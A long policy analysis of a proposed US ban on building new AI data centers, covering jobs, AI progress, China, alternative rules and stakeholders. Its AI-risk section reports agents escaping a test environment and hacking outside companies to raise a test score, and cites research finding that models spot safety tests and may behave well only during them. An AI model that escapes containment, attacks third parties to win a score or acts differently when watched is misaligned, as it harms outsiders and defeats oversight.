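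These results replace much larger estimates from May 2026, when Bahar and Wright's *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets* used data on about 770 facilities to compare counties that had gained a large data center with a weighted mix of counties that never had one. It reported that private employment rose 4 to 5 percent, or about 4,400 jobs in the median county, and that wages rose about 3 percent. The 4,400 jobs were across all private employers, whereas the revised estimate of 100 to 200 jobs covers only data processing and telecommunications. The earlier estimate of about 500 jobs in the information sector, which includes both industries, is a closer comparison.

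*Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities*, a study by business researchers Yue and Zeng (2026), compared counties before and after their first data center opened with similar counties that had none. Employment was up about 0.9 percent in the first three years and about 3.5 percent in the longer term. The long-term gain was 4.1 percent in metropolitan counties and negligible in less populous ones. Yue and Zeng explain the difference by arguing that cities already have the contractors, equipment suppliers and skilled workers a data center needs, while a rural county has to bring in many of them from elsewhere.

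*Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) accounts for developers' choice of location by predicting each county's data center growth from its distance to long-haul fiber lines and its college-educated urban population in 1980, combined with the industry's growth abroad. It estimates that from 1995 to 2020, a roughly 2.7-fold increase in a county's data center revenue raised total employment by 3.9 percent. When only counties within the same state were compared, the estimate fell to 2.6 percent and was no longer statistically significant.

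| Study | Comparison | Effect on local jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Brookings (revised) | Places with canceled projects | Data processing +56%, telecommunications +43% |
| Bahar and Wright (May 2026) | Weighted mix of counties without large data centers | All private jobs +4 to 5% |
| Yue and Zeng | Similar counties without data centers | All jobs +3.5% |
| Alvarez and colleagues | Counties with less predicted data center growth | All jobs +3.9%, or +2.6% within states |

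The effect on total employment is uncertain, and it is probably small in rural counties. Local job gains from data centers cannot be added up into a national total, because some of the workers and businesses would have been active elsewhere. For the same reason, a county that bans data centers may lose jobs to another county, whereas a national ban would prevent both from gaining them.

### Why PwC counts 5.5 million jobs

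The industry's preferred figure is much larger because it covers far more than the people who work at data centers. PwC's *Economic Contributions of Data Centers in the United States* (2026), a report for the industry's Data Center Coalition, estimates that data centers supported 5.5 million US jobs in 2024:

5.5 million = 1.0 million in the industry + 2.8 million from operations + 1.7 million from capital spending

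The 2.8 million jobs include those at suppliers, such as utilities, and at businesses where employees of data centers and their suppliers spend their wages. A restaurant worker who serves a data center technician counts partly toward the total. The 1.7 million covers the same kinds of effects from construction and equipment purchases. PwC calculates both figures with an input-output model, which uses fixed proportions to estimate how much each industry buys from the others.

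Even the 1.0 million figure is broad, since it includes part-time and self-employed workers, as well as people in other computer service industries whose work PwC considers part of running data centers. PwC's *Economic Contributions of Data Centers in the United States* (2025) used a narrower definition and put direct employment in 2023 at 603,900. The 2026 report gives 1,004,780 for the same year because its wider definition includes existing jobs that the earlier report left out.

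Existing data centers would keep operating under a ban, so the number of jobs at risk is closer to the 1.7 million linked to capital spending than to 5.5 million. The 1.7 million figure rose 56 percent in 2024, while direct employment grew by only 300 jobs, and it has probably risen further with the investment boom. But it includes jobs linked to ordinary data centers, which the federal bill might not cover. PwC also describes the jobs as "supported" by the industry, not newly created. Like CCIA's multiplier, the figure overstates the net job losses from a ban, because many of these people would find other work.

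### Construction jobs and how long they last

Building a data center employs several times as many people as running one, but for a much shorter time. A Washington Times opinion article (2026) opposing the federal bill gives figures of about 1,500 workers for construction and 100 to 200 for operation. Meta's campus in Sarpy County, Nebraska, had more than 1,300 construction workers at its peak and has created more than 300 operating jobs, according to a magazine excerpt from Bahar and Wright's *Data Centers And Local Labor Markets*.

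A large data center usually takes about two years to build, though a campus built in stages can employ crews for longer. If a site averaged 750 construction workers over two years, it would provide 1,500 years of work. A permanent staff of 150 would provide twice as much over 20 years. Alvarez and colleagues find a similar pattern across counties, with an effect on construction employment more than eight times as large from 1995 to 2005 as over the whole period to 2020.

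No official count of data center construction workers exists. Revelio Labs' *Data centers are spreading the AI boom beyond tech hubs* reports that demand for these workers has risen over 430 percent since ChatGPT's launch and that more than 700 projects are in development. If half of those projects were under construction, with an average of 750 workers each, they would employ about 260,000 people. The true number could easily be half or twice that.

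The Washington Times article argues that a ban would move these jobs overseas, though the federal bill's export ban would limit that. American construction workers would lose the work either way, because a site in Norway would hire mostly local electricians.

### Comparing the jobs saved and lost

Whether a ban would save more jobs than it cost depends mainly on how fast AI would otherwise eliminate them. The decline of 700,000 white-collar jobs since April 2023 works out to about 200,000 a year. By the estimate above, AI would advance about 45 percent more slowly under a ban. If job losses slowed by the same proportion, the ban would have these effects:

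| Assumption | Jobs lost to AI each year without a ban | Losses a ban would delay each year |
|---|---|---|
| AI caused half the recent decline | 100,000 | 45,000 |
| AI caused all of it | 200,000 | 90,000 |
| Farley's forecast is right | 1.6 million | 720,000 |

If Farley's forecast means that half of about 32 million white-collar jobs would be lost over ten years, a ban would within months delay more job losses than the 260,000 construction jobs it would eliminate. If AI caused half the recent decline, reaching that point would take nearly six years, assuming none of the construction workers found other jobs. In either case, the benefit would be temporary unless Congress used the delay to prevent the losses or help the people affected.

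Construction workers, including electricians, pipefitters and laborers, would lose work first, within weeks. Suppliers would then cut jobs as their orders ran out. If Yue and Zeng are right, cities would also lose more future permanent jobs than rural counties.

A ban's employment benefits would go mainly to young people looking for office work, and would build up over years. Few of them could know that they had a job because of the ban, just as few can now tell whether an employer turned them down because of AI. Missing out on a first job may also do lasting harm, because entry-level work gives people the experience they need for better positions. Comparing only the number of jobs would leave out that harm, and would count a two-year construction contract the same as a long career.

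No study has measured how employment responds to the supply or price of computing capacity, so the assumption that job losses would slow by 45 percent is untested. Nor does anyone know how many new occupations AI would create, or how many of those a ban would delay. The federal bill would require quarterly reports on the number of temporary and permanent jobs at each AI data center, but not a similar count of jobs lost to AI.

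## Whether stopping construction reduces the risks of advanced AI

A construction ban would probably delay more dangerous AI systems by months without preventing them. On current estimates, freezing the number of chips would slow AI progress by about 30 percent, though the figure ranges from 17 to 65 percent under plausible assumptions. Companies could also still use their existing chips for riskier work.

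### The argument for slowing AI down

Supporters of a ban fear that people will lose control of powerful AI systems or use them for attacks, and that research on preventing this is falling behind. More computing capacity makes AI more capable, and a government can stop a building from going up much more easily than it can stop people from copying software. Limiting construction would therefore give safety research and Congress time to catch up.

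The federal moratorium bill relies mainly on warnings from prominent people. It quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as saying there is a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will "wipe us out." This figure is his personal judgment, since there are no past cases from which to calculate it. The bill also cites a call by Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.

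Supporters gained more concrete evidence after the bill's introduction. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI head Sam Altman said the incident forced the company to pause its model training. He later said developers might have to slow down so that society could prepare.

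Dario Amodei of Anthropic drew a stronger conclusion in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He warned that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar flaws might take over the entire internet by hijacking computers, and could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The July incident showed that agents can escape a test and attack targets nobody gave them. But it did little economic damage, and the forecast of a much worse attack is Amodei's judgment.

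Safety testing also appears to be getting harder. *Notes*, published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes a November 2026 study covering 19 tests of whether models behave as intended and 36 tests of what they can do. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake. A model that recognizes a safety test might behave well only during the test.

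A delay reduces risk only if people use the time to make AI safer. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the dangerous behavior that researchers wanted to study. He now believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent it on safety. The federal bill does not fund safety research or require companies to do more of it.

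### How much a ban would slow progress

The capability of new models depends on how many chips developers have and how efficiently they use them. Researchers combine the two in a measure called effective compute:

effective compute = computing capacity × efficiency of methods

If better algorithms and training data make training twice as efficient, a developer can train an equally capable model with half the computation.

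Suppose computing capacity and efficiency each triple every year, so that effective compute grows ninefold. With the number of chips frozen, it would grow only threefold. Each multiplication of effective compute by the same factor tends to bring a similar gain in capability, so the fair comparison uses logarithms:

speed under a ban ÷ normal speed = log(growth of methods) ÷ log(growth of methods × growth of chips)

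In this example the result is log 3 ÷ log 9, or one half, so developers would need two years to make the progress they would otherwise have made in one.

Current estimates imply that a ban would slow AI progress by less than the 45 percent used in the employment estimate above, which assumed that methods improve only threefold a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the researcher Anson Ho's best guess is that methods improve tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50. Computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. With these central figures, a ban would slow progress by 29 percent.

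| Assumption about methods | Yearly growth without a ban | Yearly growth with a ban | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve 2-fold a year | 5.2-fold | 2-fold | 58% |
| Improve 10-fold | 26-fold | 10-fold | 29% |
| Improve 50-fold | 130-fold | 50-fold | 20% |
| Improve 10-fold, but only 3.2-fold under a ban | 26-fold | 3.2-fold | 65% |
| Improve 100-fold because AI does more of the research | 260-fold | 100-fold | 17% |

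On the central estimate, an ability that is a year away would take about 17 months to arrive under a ban. To gain the extra year that Amodei wants, the ban would have to begin about 2.4 years before a critical ability would otherwise arrive. If his estimate of 6 to 12 months until a dangerous swarm is right, a ban would extend that to only about 8 to 17 months.

Published estimates of how fast AI methods improve vary widely, from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, because companies rarely disclose how much computation they use and good data exist for few models. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* would imply a slowdown of just 19 percent. Its estimate measures how much less computation later models need to match abilities that earlier models already had. Matching an existing level of ability is easier than reaching a new one, partly because a developer can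 train a new model on an older model's answers.

The table's fourth row covers the possibility that a shortage of chips for experiments would also slow the improvement of methods. Researchers could not just run smaller experiments instead, because these are often misleading. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale.

Other methods bring their full benefit only at large scale. In one comparison that Ho describes, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less computation than an older design in small training runs, and 26 times less in runs 30 times larger. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* summarizes a 2025 paper that argues that a handful of methods like this account for most of the measured progress in one important stage of training. If so,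 some of the progress credited to better methods actually comes from larger training runs, and would fade if the number of chips stopped growing. The evidence is thin, because the paper extrapolates from small experiments to runs about 100,000 times larger. Ho also notes that models had recently improved without much growth in training computation, probably because of better data.

AI could offset much of a ban's effect by speeding up AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the length of software task a model can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. In July, METR (2026) cited AI company staff and other researchers who estimated that AI makes them about two to four times as productive, but it urged caution because these are self-reports. If AI doubled the pace at which methods improve, from one tenfold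 gain a year to two tenfold gains, progress under a ban would be faster than it is today without one (last row of the table).

However, AI systems that do research also need chips, and under a ban they would compete for them with experiments and paying customers. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, some economists also doubt that adding millions of AI researchers would speed up progress in proportion, because someone has to divide the work and combine the results. Ho thinks a shortage of chips would probably prevent AI from improving itself faster and faster. If that is right, a ban could matter most once AI does nearly all the research, because chips would then be the main remaining limit.

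### Whether existing data centers are enough

Opponents of a ban can object that companies already have enough chips to build dangerous models. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). One million would be enough for dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. If methods become ten times as efficient each year, a model that needs a million chips today would need only 100,000 next year.

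Developers can also improve a model without repeating pretraining, the most expensive part of its training, in which it learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterward, the developer rewards the model for good answers. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that predict text about equally well but score 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

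Supporters can reply that a ban only has to delay the most capable systems, which would take longer to produce with existing chips. A ban would also limit how many copies of a model could run at once. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, much faster than its computing capacity, because newer chips are better suited to running agents. A ban would stop most of that growth in the United States, so it might restrict the use of large groups of agents more than it restricted training.

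The argument that a ban would reduce risk is much weaker for misuse than for loss of control. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack can use an existing model, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on chips that a ban would leave in place.

### Moving chips from customers to research

Leading developers could keep growing under a ban by taking over chips that others now use. Epoch AI's central estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the worldwide total at about 16 million. If the five companies somehow obtained all 16 million, their computing capacity would grow about 2.6-fold, as much as a normal year of construction would provide.

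AI companies could also shift their own chips from serving customers to research. OpenAI split its computing capacity about evenly between the two in 2025. Moving all of it to research would double its research capacity, an increase equal to about nine months of growth at the current rate.

Chips are already moving to the leading developers. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Musk's Colossus 1 data center, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of its larger successor. Shifting chips from serving customers to research is harder, because customers' payments fund the research, and higher rents under a ban would make each diverted chip more costly. A company might still accept the loss for a few months if it expected to build a much better model than its rivals. Each of these shifts can happen only once, so a long ban would eventually limit research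 too.

Unlike the federal bill, California's Senate Bill 27 would restrict how owners use their chips. Introduced on December 8, 2026, it would cap the share of computing capacity that the largest developers may devote to advanced AI research and training, starting in April 2027. It would apply to companies that had spent more than $1 billion on such work in the past year and had trained at least one very large model. In *Analyzing SB 27* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who have advised one of the bill's sponsoring organizations, think the bill could meaningfully slow AI development. A company subject to the cap could still expand its research by building more data centers, as long as it expanded its other work in proportion. A construction ban would prevent it from expanding this way.

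### Development in China and elsewhere

The most common objection is that China would take the lead if the United States stopped building. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that halting AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

China is far behind the United States in AI chips. Huawei's AI data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the largest American site, Musk's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI. For the country as a whole, the smuggling estimate given earlier implies that China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about a tenth of all AI chips sold worldwide.

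How long the American lead would last depends on how fast China could grow. Suppose the United States had seven times China's computing capacity when a ban began:

years until China draws level = log 7 ÷ log(China's yearly growth)

China's computing capacity would match that of the United States in about two years if it grew 2.6-fold a year, and in nearly five if it grew 1.5-fold a year. The slower rate is more plausible at first, because Huawei can make relatively few chips and the bill's export ban would cut off the legal supply of American ones. A one-year ban would therefore not give China the lead in computing capacity, but a ten-year ban probably would.

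The American lead over China is smaller in models than in chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to match OpenAI's o1 model within months while using less computation. Chinese developers rely partly on distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Slower American progress would also slow them by giving them less to copy. That effect would end once Chinese models caught up, and distillation accounts for only part of their progress.

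Amodei's response to concerns about China also supports a limited delay better than an open-ended ban. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports his argument that the United States has other ways to hold China back and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei supports three bills to tighten chip controls, including the Chip Security Act. But the advantage would shrink every month that only the United States paused, and the federal bill has no provision for ending the ban if China comes close to catching up.

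If the main danger is that people lose control of AI, an American ban would reduce it only if foreign developers also slowed down or were at least as careful as American ones, because a system could still escape in another country. The White House took steps in September toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but far short of a joint limit. Friendly countries might matter more than China in the first year of a ban, because American companies could legally rent the chips already there.

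### A sudden jump when the ban ends

During a ban, researchers would keep finding methods that work best in training runs larger than existing computing capacity could support. When construction resumed, developers could apply all of these methods at once. A ban would also give developers a stronger reason to look for better methods, because they would have almost no other way to improve their models.

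Something similar may have happened at OpenAI. Researchers measure pretraining by its loss, the error a model makes in predicting text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyzes 13 OpenAI models and finds that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

One possible explanation is that OpenAI had been unable to scale up pretraining for two years while its researchers kept finding better methods. When it solved the problem in early 2026, it could combine that research with chips it already had. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong, tentatively proposes this explanation. AI's growing role in research could also have contributed.

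As a rough estimate, if chips would otherwise have grown 2.6-fold a year, a two-year ban would leave developers with about a seventh of the computing capacity they would have had. If they made up the whole shortfall in the year after the ban, on top of that year's normal growth, chips would grow 17.6-fold. If methods also improved tenfold that year, effective compute would grow 176-fold, which on a logarithmic scale is about 60 percent faster than normal.

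Catching up after a ban would probably take longer than a year, because a large data center takes about two years to build. Developers could fill finished but empty buildings and half-built campuses sooner. Once they caught up, they would have no more computing capacity than they would have had without the ban. The danger is that safety researchers and governments would have less time to react to each new model during the catch-up.

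Congress could reduce the jump by letting construction resume gradually. The federal review of AI products that the bill calls for would also help, but it would cover only their release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, and a company could use an unreleased model to help build the next one without submitting it for approval.

### Other measures aimed at the same risk

A treaty capping computing capacity would deal with relocation better than a national ban, because it would bind every country that joined. The agreement that Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025 would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 probably needed. It would also restrict research into better training methods, because if methods improved tenfold a year, developers could make up that 20-fold difference in about 16 months. But a treaty needs the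 agreement of rival governments, above all China's, while Congress could impose a construction ban by itself.

A country could also act on its own to limit large training runs. The open letter of March 2023, which the federal bill cites, asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Unlike a construction ban, such a limit would apply to existing data centers. It would also let hospitals and businesses keep adding chips to run finished models. But the limit would not slow the spread of AI agents or the many smaller experiments that improve methods.

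Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss. A company would not train a model past a limit until it was better at understanding and monitoring AI. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on behalf of Anthropic but noted that loss does not reflect what a model learns from reinforcement learning. Developers under such a limit would have a reason to do more reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own, and could use the waiting time to find better training methods. A construction ban would create similar incentives but would also limit the chips available for reinforcement learning.

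More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier," published on July 28, 2026 (Nolan (2026)). By August 2 it had 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei, Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever, a former OpenAI chief scientist (Willison (2026)). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, stresses that they wanted to prepare for a slowdown and were not asking for one yet. The statement alone would therefore not restrain AI development. But tools for checking what companies and countries do with their chips would make both a treaty and a limit on training more credible.

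Amodei's November plan for legislation would regulate how companies develop AI. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators working inside companies. It would also include broader measures to pace development and a "speed limit" that makes companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model, one of the most capable available, to improve the next. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, which could lengthen over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026). Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026).

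If a company finished two frontier models a year, waits of 60 to 90 days would keep its newest model out of research for four to six months a year. The loss of progress would be smaller, because the company could keep using the previous model. A construction ban would reduce progress by about three and a half months a year on the central estimate, but it would still let a company use a new model to develop its successor as soon as training ended.

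| Measure | What it restrains that a building ban does not | What it leaves free that a building ban restrains |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty cap on compute | Growth in every country that joins | Construction until governments agree |
| Limit on large training runs | Training in existing data centers | More chips for running models and for small experiments |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Nothing yet | All construction |
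| Amodei's plan | Unsafe testing and rapid self-improvement on existing chips | Growth in the number of chips |
| California's Senate Bill 27 | The share of chips used for research | Growth in total computing capacity |

Amodei's plan requires inspectors to understand what happens inside a company much more than a building ban does. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei called for a slower one. Legal waiting periods and independent evaluators would partly address that criticism, but a voluntary 14-day wait does not, because Anthropic can shorten it at any time.

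## Who supports and opposes a ban, and what they propose instead

Environmental groups, some unions and a small but growing number of House Democrats support a national ban on new AI data centers. The technology industry, the building trades unions and the White House oppose it. Many policy experts share the supporters' concerns but would let construction continue under rules that make data centers pay their own costs.

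### Supporters of a ban

Food & Water Watch is an environmental group that fights data center projects in several states. In October 2025 it became the first national organization to call for a full national moratorium, according to its *Comprehensive Report Details Case for Nationwide Moratorium on New Data Centers* (2026). In June 2026 it organized a letter to Congress from more than 520 groups, including Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and Americans for Financial Reform.

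In the letter, the groups blame data centers for fossil fuel pollution, strained water supplies and higher electricity prices, and blame AI for lost jobs and economic concentration. They ask for a halt to new "hyperscale" data centers, which might spare small AI sites that the federal bill could stop. Some of the groups want time to write rules, but others may want a permanent ban. Emily Wurth, Food & Water Watch's organizing director, says in the group's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026) that people need to consider "not how, but if" the industry can operate responsibly.

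Representative Frank Pallone, who is in line to chair the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has narrower aims. He backs a halt until Congress can ensure that data centers don't harm "our nation's air, water, and power bills," according to his office's *Pallone supports national AI data center moratorium*. Congress could meet those conditions with environmental and utility laws, without regulating AI or sharing its profits.

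### The AI Now Institute's time limit

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, calls the Sanders bill a "strong example" but recommends a "time-bound" halt to the approval and construction of new data centers. During the halt, states, local governments and utility commissions would write their own regulations. The Sanders bill has no time limit and leaves the regulations to Congress.

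The AI Now design would let construction resume when the time limit ran out, even if no state had written a rule, whereas the bill would keep construction illegal if nobody acted. Delay would therefore benefit developers under a time limit and opponents of data centers under the bill.

AI Now does not say how long a pause should last, and a short one might not give a legislature time to act. The Texas legislature, for example, normally meets only in the first half of odd-numbered years, so a one-year pause that began in July 2027 would end before its next regular session.

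AI Now's proposal would also cover all new data centers, not just those for AI, and includes no export ban or conditions on AI safety or wealth sharing. Its halt on approvals would probably need redrafting, because Congress cannot order counties to stop issuing permits.

### Industry, business groups and the White House

The Data Center Coalition, whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, has the most direct financial interest in defeating a ban. Its federal affairs director, Cy McNeill, said a moratorium would limit internet capacity, raise costs for families and eliminate "hundreds of thousands of high-wage jobs," according to an Associated Press report carried by AM 590 The Answer.

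The jobs claim is plausible if it counts everyone whose work would stop, since a rough estimate puts the number of data center construction workers at 260,000, though many would find other jobs. The claim about internet capacity is weaker because, under the federal bill, existing sites would keep running and companies could still build many ordinary data centers.

The head of Associated Builders and Contractors, a trade group of mostly nonunion construction firms, argues that a federal halt would kill construction jobs and undercut local decision-making (Washington Examiner's *A data center moratorium would undermine America’s future*). A national ban would indeed overrule towns that want a data center. The group's members also have a reason to dislike the bill's terms for ending the ban, which would require union labor standards on later projects.

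Omaar (2026) argues in *The Sanders-AOC Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Add Up* that none of the bill's concerns, "pursued in good faith," leads to halting construction. Omaar works at the Center for Data Innovation, part of a think tank that technology companies help fund.

The Trump administration opposes a ban mainly because of competition with China. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said a moratorium would amount to waving a "surrender flag," and Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, agreed. Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, who co-chairs House Democrats' commission on AI, told Long and Webb that handing AI to China "makes zero sense."

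Some in the industry see the public's complaints as a threat they must address. Caleb Max, head of the National Artificial Intelligence Association, a trade group, warned after New York's pause that things would get "a lot worse" unless the industry began solving the problem.

### Where unions stand

Unions whose members build data centers oppose a ban, while some unions whose members may have to work with AI support one. The AFL-CIO, a federation of 65 unions with nearly 15 million workers, includes unions on both sides.

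| Union | Main membership | Position |
|---|---|---|
| North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU) | Construction workers | Promotes data center construction |
| International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) | Electricians | Opposes any ban |
| United Association | Plumbers and pipefitters | Opposes a national ban |
| National Nurses United | Nurses | Endorses the federal bill |
| American Association of University Professors (AAUP) | Professors | Endorses the federal bill |
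| Association of Flight Attendants | Flight attendants | Wants a slowdown but has not endorsed the bill |
| American Federation of Teachers | Teachers | Wants safeguards, not a moratorium |

The AAUP is affiliated with the teachers' federation but broke with it by endorsing the bill. It rejects what it calls a false choice between good union jobs and democratic oversight of technology. Nurses' leaders complain that hospitals use AI to justify unsafe staffing and override nurses' judgment. Neither union would lose work if construction stopped. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026) is the source for most of these positions.

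Electricians would lose a lot of work under a ban. Data centers account for only 2.3 percent of US construction spending, but electrical subcontractors receive 45 to 70 percent of what a typical one costs to build, according to IBEW's *‘Essential to the Future of AI’* (2026). In May 2026, the union urged its roughly 900,000 members to lobby Congress against bans and for strong labor standards. The United Association (2026) wrote to Pallone two days after he endorsed a moratorium to express its "strong opposition" and note that it had more than 1,000 members in his district.

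The federal bill would eventually require union jobs at new data centers, which is much of what the building trades want. But their members would first lose their current work for as long as the ban lasted. Jason Shedlock, who heads Maine's building trades council, responded to critics, who often dismiss construction jobs as temporary, by saying that the industry is "about a string of temporary jobs." Maine unions had supported a bill to study data center restrictions but withdrew their support when lawmakers added a temporary ban.

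Construction unions also have growing ties to AI companies. *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules* (Plautz, 2026) reports that NABTU announced a partnership with OpenAI in March and expanded one with Microsoft in April, both involving training.

The AFL-CIO's June convention called for union labor on data centers and for technology companies to pay their share of energy and water costs, but did not endorse a halt to construction. NABTU (2026) takes a similar approach by backing Senator Chris Van Hollen's Power for the People Act, which would encourage data centers to supply their own power, cover the costs they create and meet labor standards.

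### Experts who prefer rules to a ban

Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) accepts that a local pause can give residents time to decide what they want, but argues that it will accomplish little unless officials use it to collect data, inform residents and negotiate with companies. It recommends public reporting and binding protection for electricity customers, and favors community benefit agreements, in which a developer makes commitments to a community in return for its support.

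Brookings points out that companies keep much of their data private, so researchers' estimates of environmental harm vary widely, which makes it harder to write good rules. A ban would not solve this by itself. The quarterly reports in the federal bill would help, and Congress could require them without stopping construction.

Brookings also says that moratoriums will not slow projects already under way. That is often true of local pauses, but the federal bill would stop work on half-built sites.

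Jeffrey Depp (2026) makes a more fundamental objection in *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button*, published on Truth on the Market, the blog of the International Center for Law & Economics, a research center that favors free markets. He argues that a moratorium adds no power plants, transformers or transmission lines, so the shortage remains, and that banned projects and their investment go elsewhere.

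A pause does not add supply, but it can reduce a shortage by lowering demand, as the earlier estimate for PJM showed. Depp's point about relocation is a strong objection to a county ban but a much weaker one to a national ban, especially if the United States also blocked chip exports.

Depp's best argument is that regulators lack information about which projects are serious, and a freeze would treat serious and speculative ones alike. Texas regulators reported a queue of roughly 1,800 proposed projects totaling 474 GW, more than five times the state's record peak demand, and about 90 percent of it was for data centers. Only 28 of 377 companies answered a state survey about their plans. Instead of a freeze, Depp would require developers to prove they control a site, pay a deposit they lose if they make no progress, and sign contracts with minimum payments. These rules would improve grid planning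 and reduce the risk to other customers, but would do nothing about unemployment or dangerous AI.

### What the alternatives would do

The strictest alternative is the Guaranteeing Rate Insulation from Data Centers (GRID) Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced in February 2026. New data centers would have to use power sources separate from the grid, and existing ones would have ten years to switch, according to *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bill to Prevent Data Centers from Increasing Electricity Costs* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2026). The requirement for new sites would start at 20 MW, according to *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026).

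Leaving the grid would be expensive because a site would need its own spare capacity. A 100 MW data center with 25 MW gas turbines might install six of them, or 150 MW, so that it could keep running if one broke while another was under repair. More gas turbines could also increase local pollution. In Memphis, residents feared that the turbines at xAI's data center would worsen the air, and the NAACP sued the company.

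The GRID Act could raise some customers' bills when existing data centers leave. In the earlier example, a large data center's arrival lowered the utility's grid charge from $100 per megawatt-hour to $85, or raised it to $111 if the utility had to spend another $300 million a year. If the data center then left, the charge would return to $100 in the first case and rise to $130 in the second, unless the utility could recover the money from its former customer.

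The Ratepayer Protection Act, which the House passed by 417 votes to 3 in September, would require state regulators to consider charging data centers for the generation, transmission and local distribution equipment they need. The bill applies to customers of 100 MW or more, according to Latitude Media's *One Senate Democrat's answer to Trump's ratepayer protection pledge*. A regulator could hold a hearing and then reject the idea. *House Republicans Pass the Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026), from Speaker Mike Johnson's office, therefore overstates the bill's effect when it says the legislation "ensures" companies are responsible for these costs.

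Many utilities are already making this change through large-load tariffs, which are special rates for very large customers. These tariffs often include long contracts, minimum bills and exit fees. Depp cites a Data Center Coalition-funded study that found at least 38 such tariffs since 2018, 30 of them from 2025 and early 2026. The research firm ClearView Energy Partners concluded that the House bill would "largely reinforce" this trend (Howland, 2026, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*).

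Senator Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, the senior Democrat on the Senate energy committee, blocked the House bill on September 17 by objecting to its passage without a vote. "Congress needs to pass real legislation with real teeth," he said, according to NewsRadio710's *Democrat Blocks Bill On Data Center Electricity Costs* (2026). He offered his own GRID Savings Act instead, but Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, objected.

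Heinrich's bill would require data centers of 150 MW or more to pay for the grid upgrades they need. Despite its similar name, it would not make data centers leave the grid. It is stricter than the House bill because it would bind companies, but narrower because it covers only transmission. Neither bill would prevent price increases caused by scarcer electricity.

In March 2026, technology companies signed the White House's voluntary Ratepayer Protection Pledge, promising to build, bring or buy the power their data centers need. By September the pledge had over 300 signers, including utilities, according to Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026).

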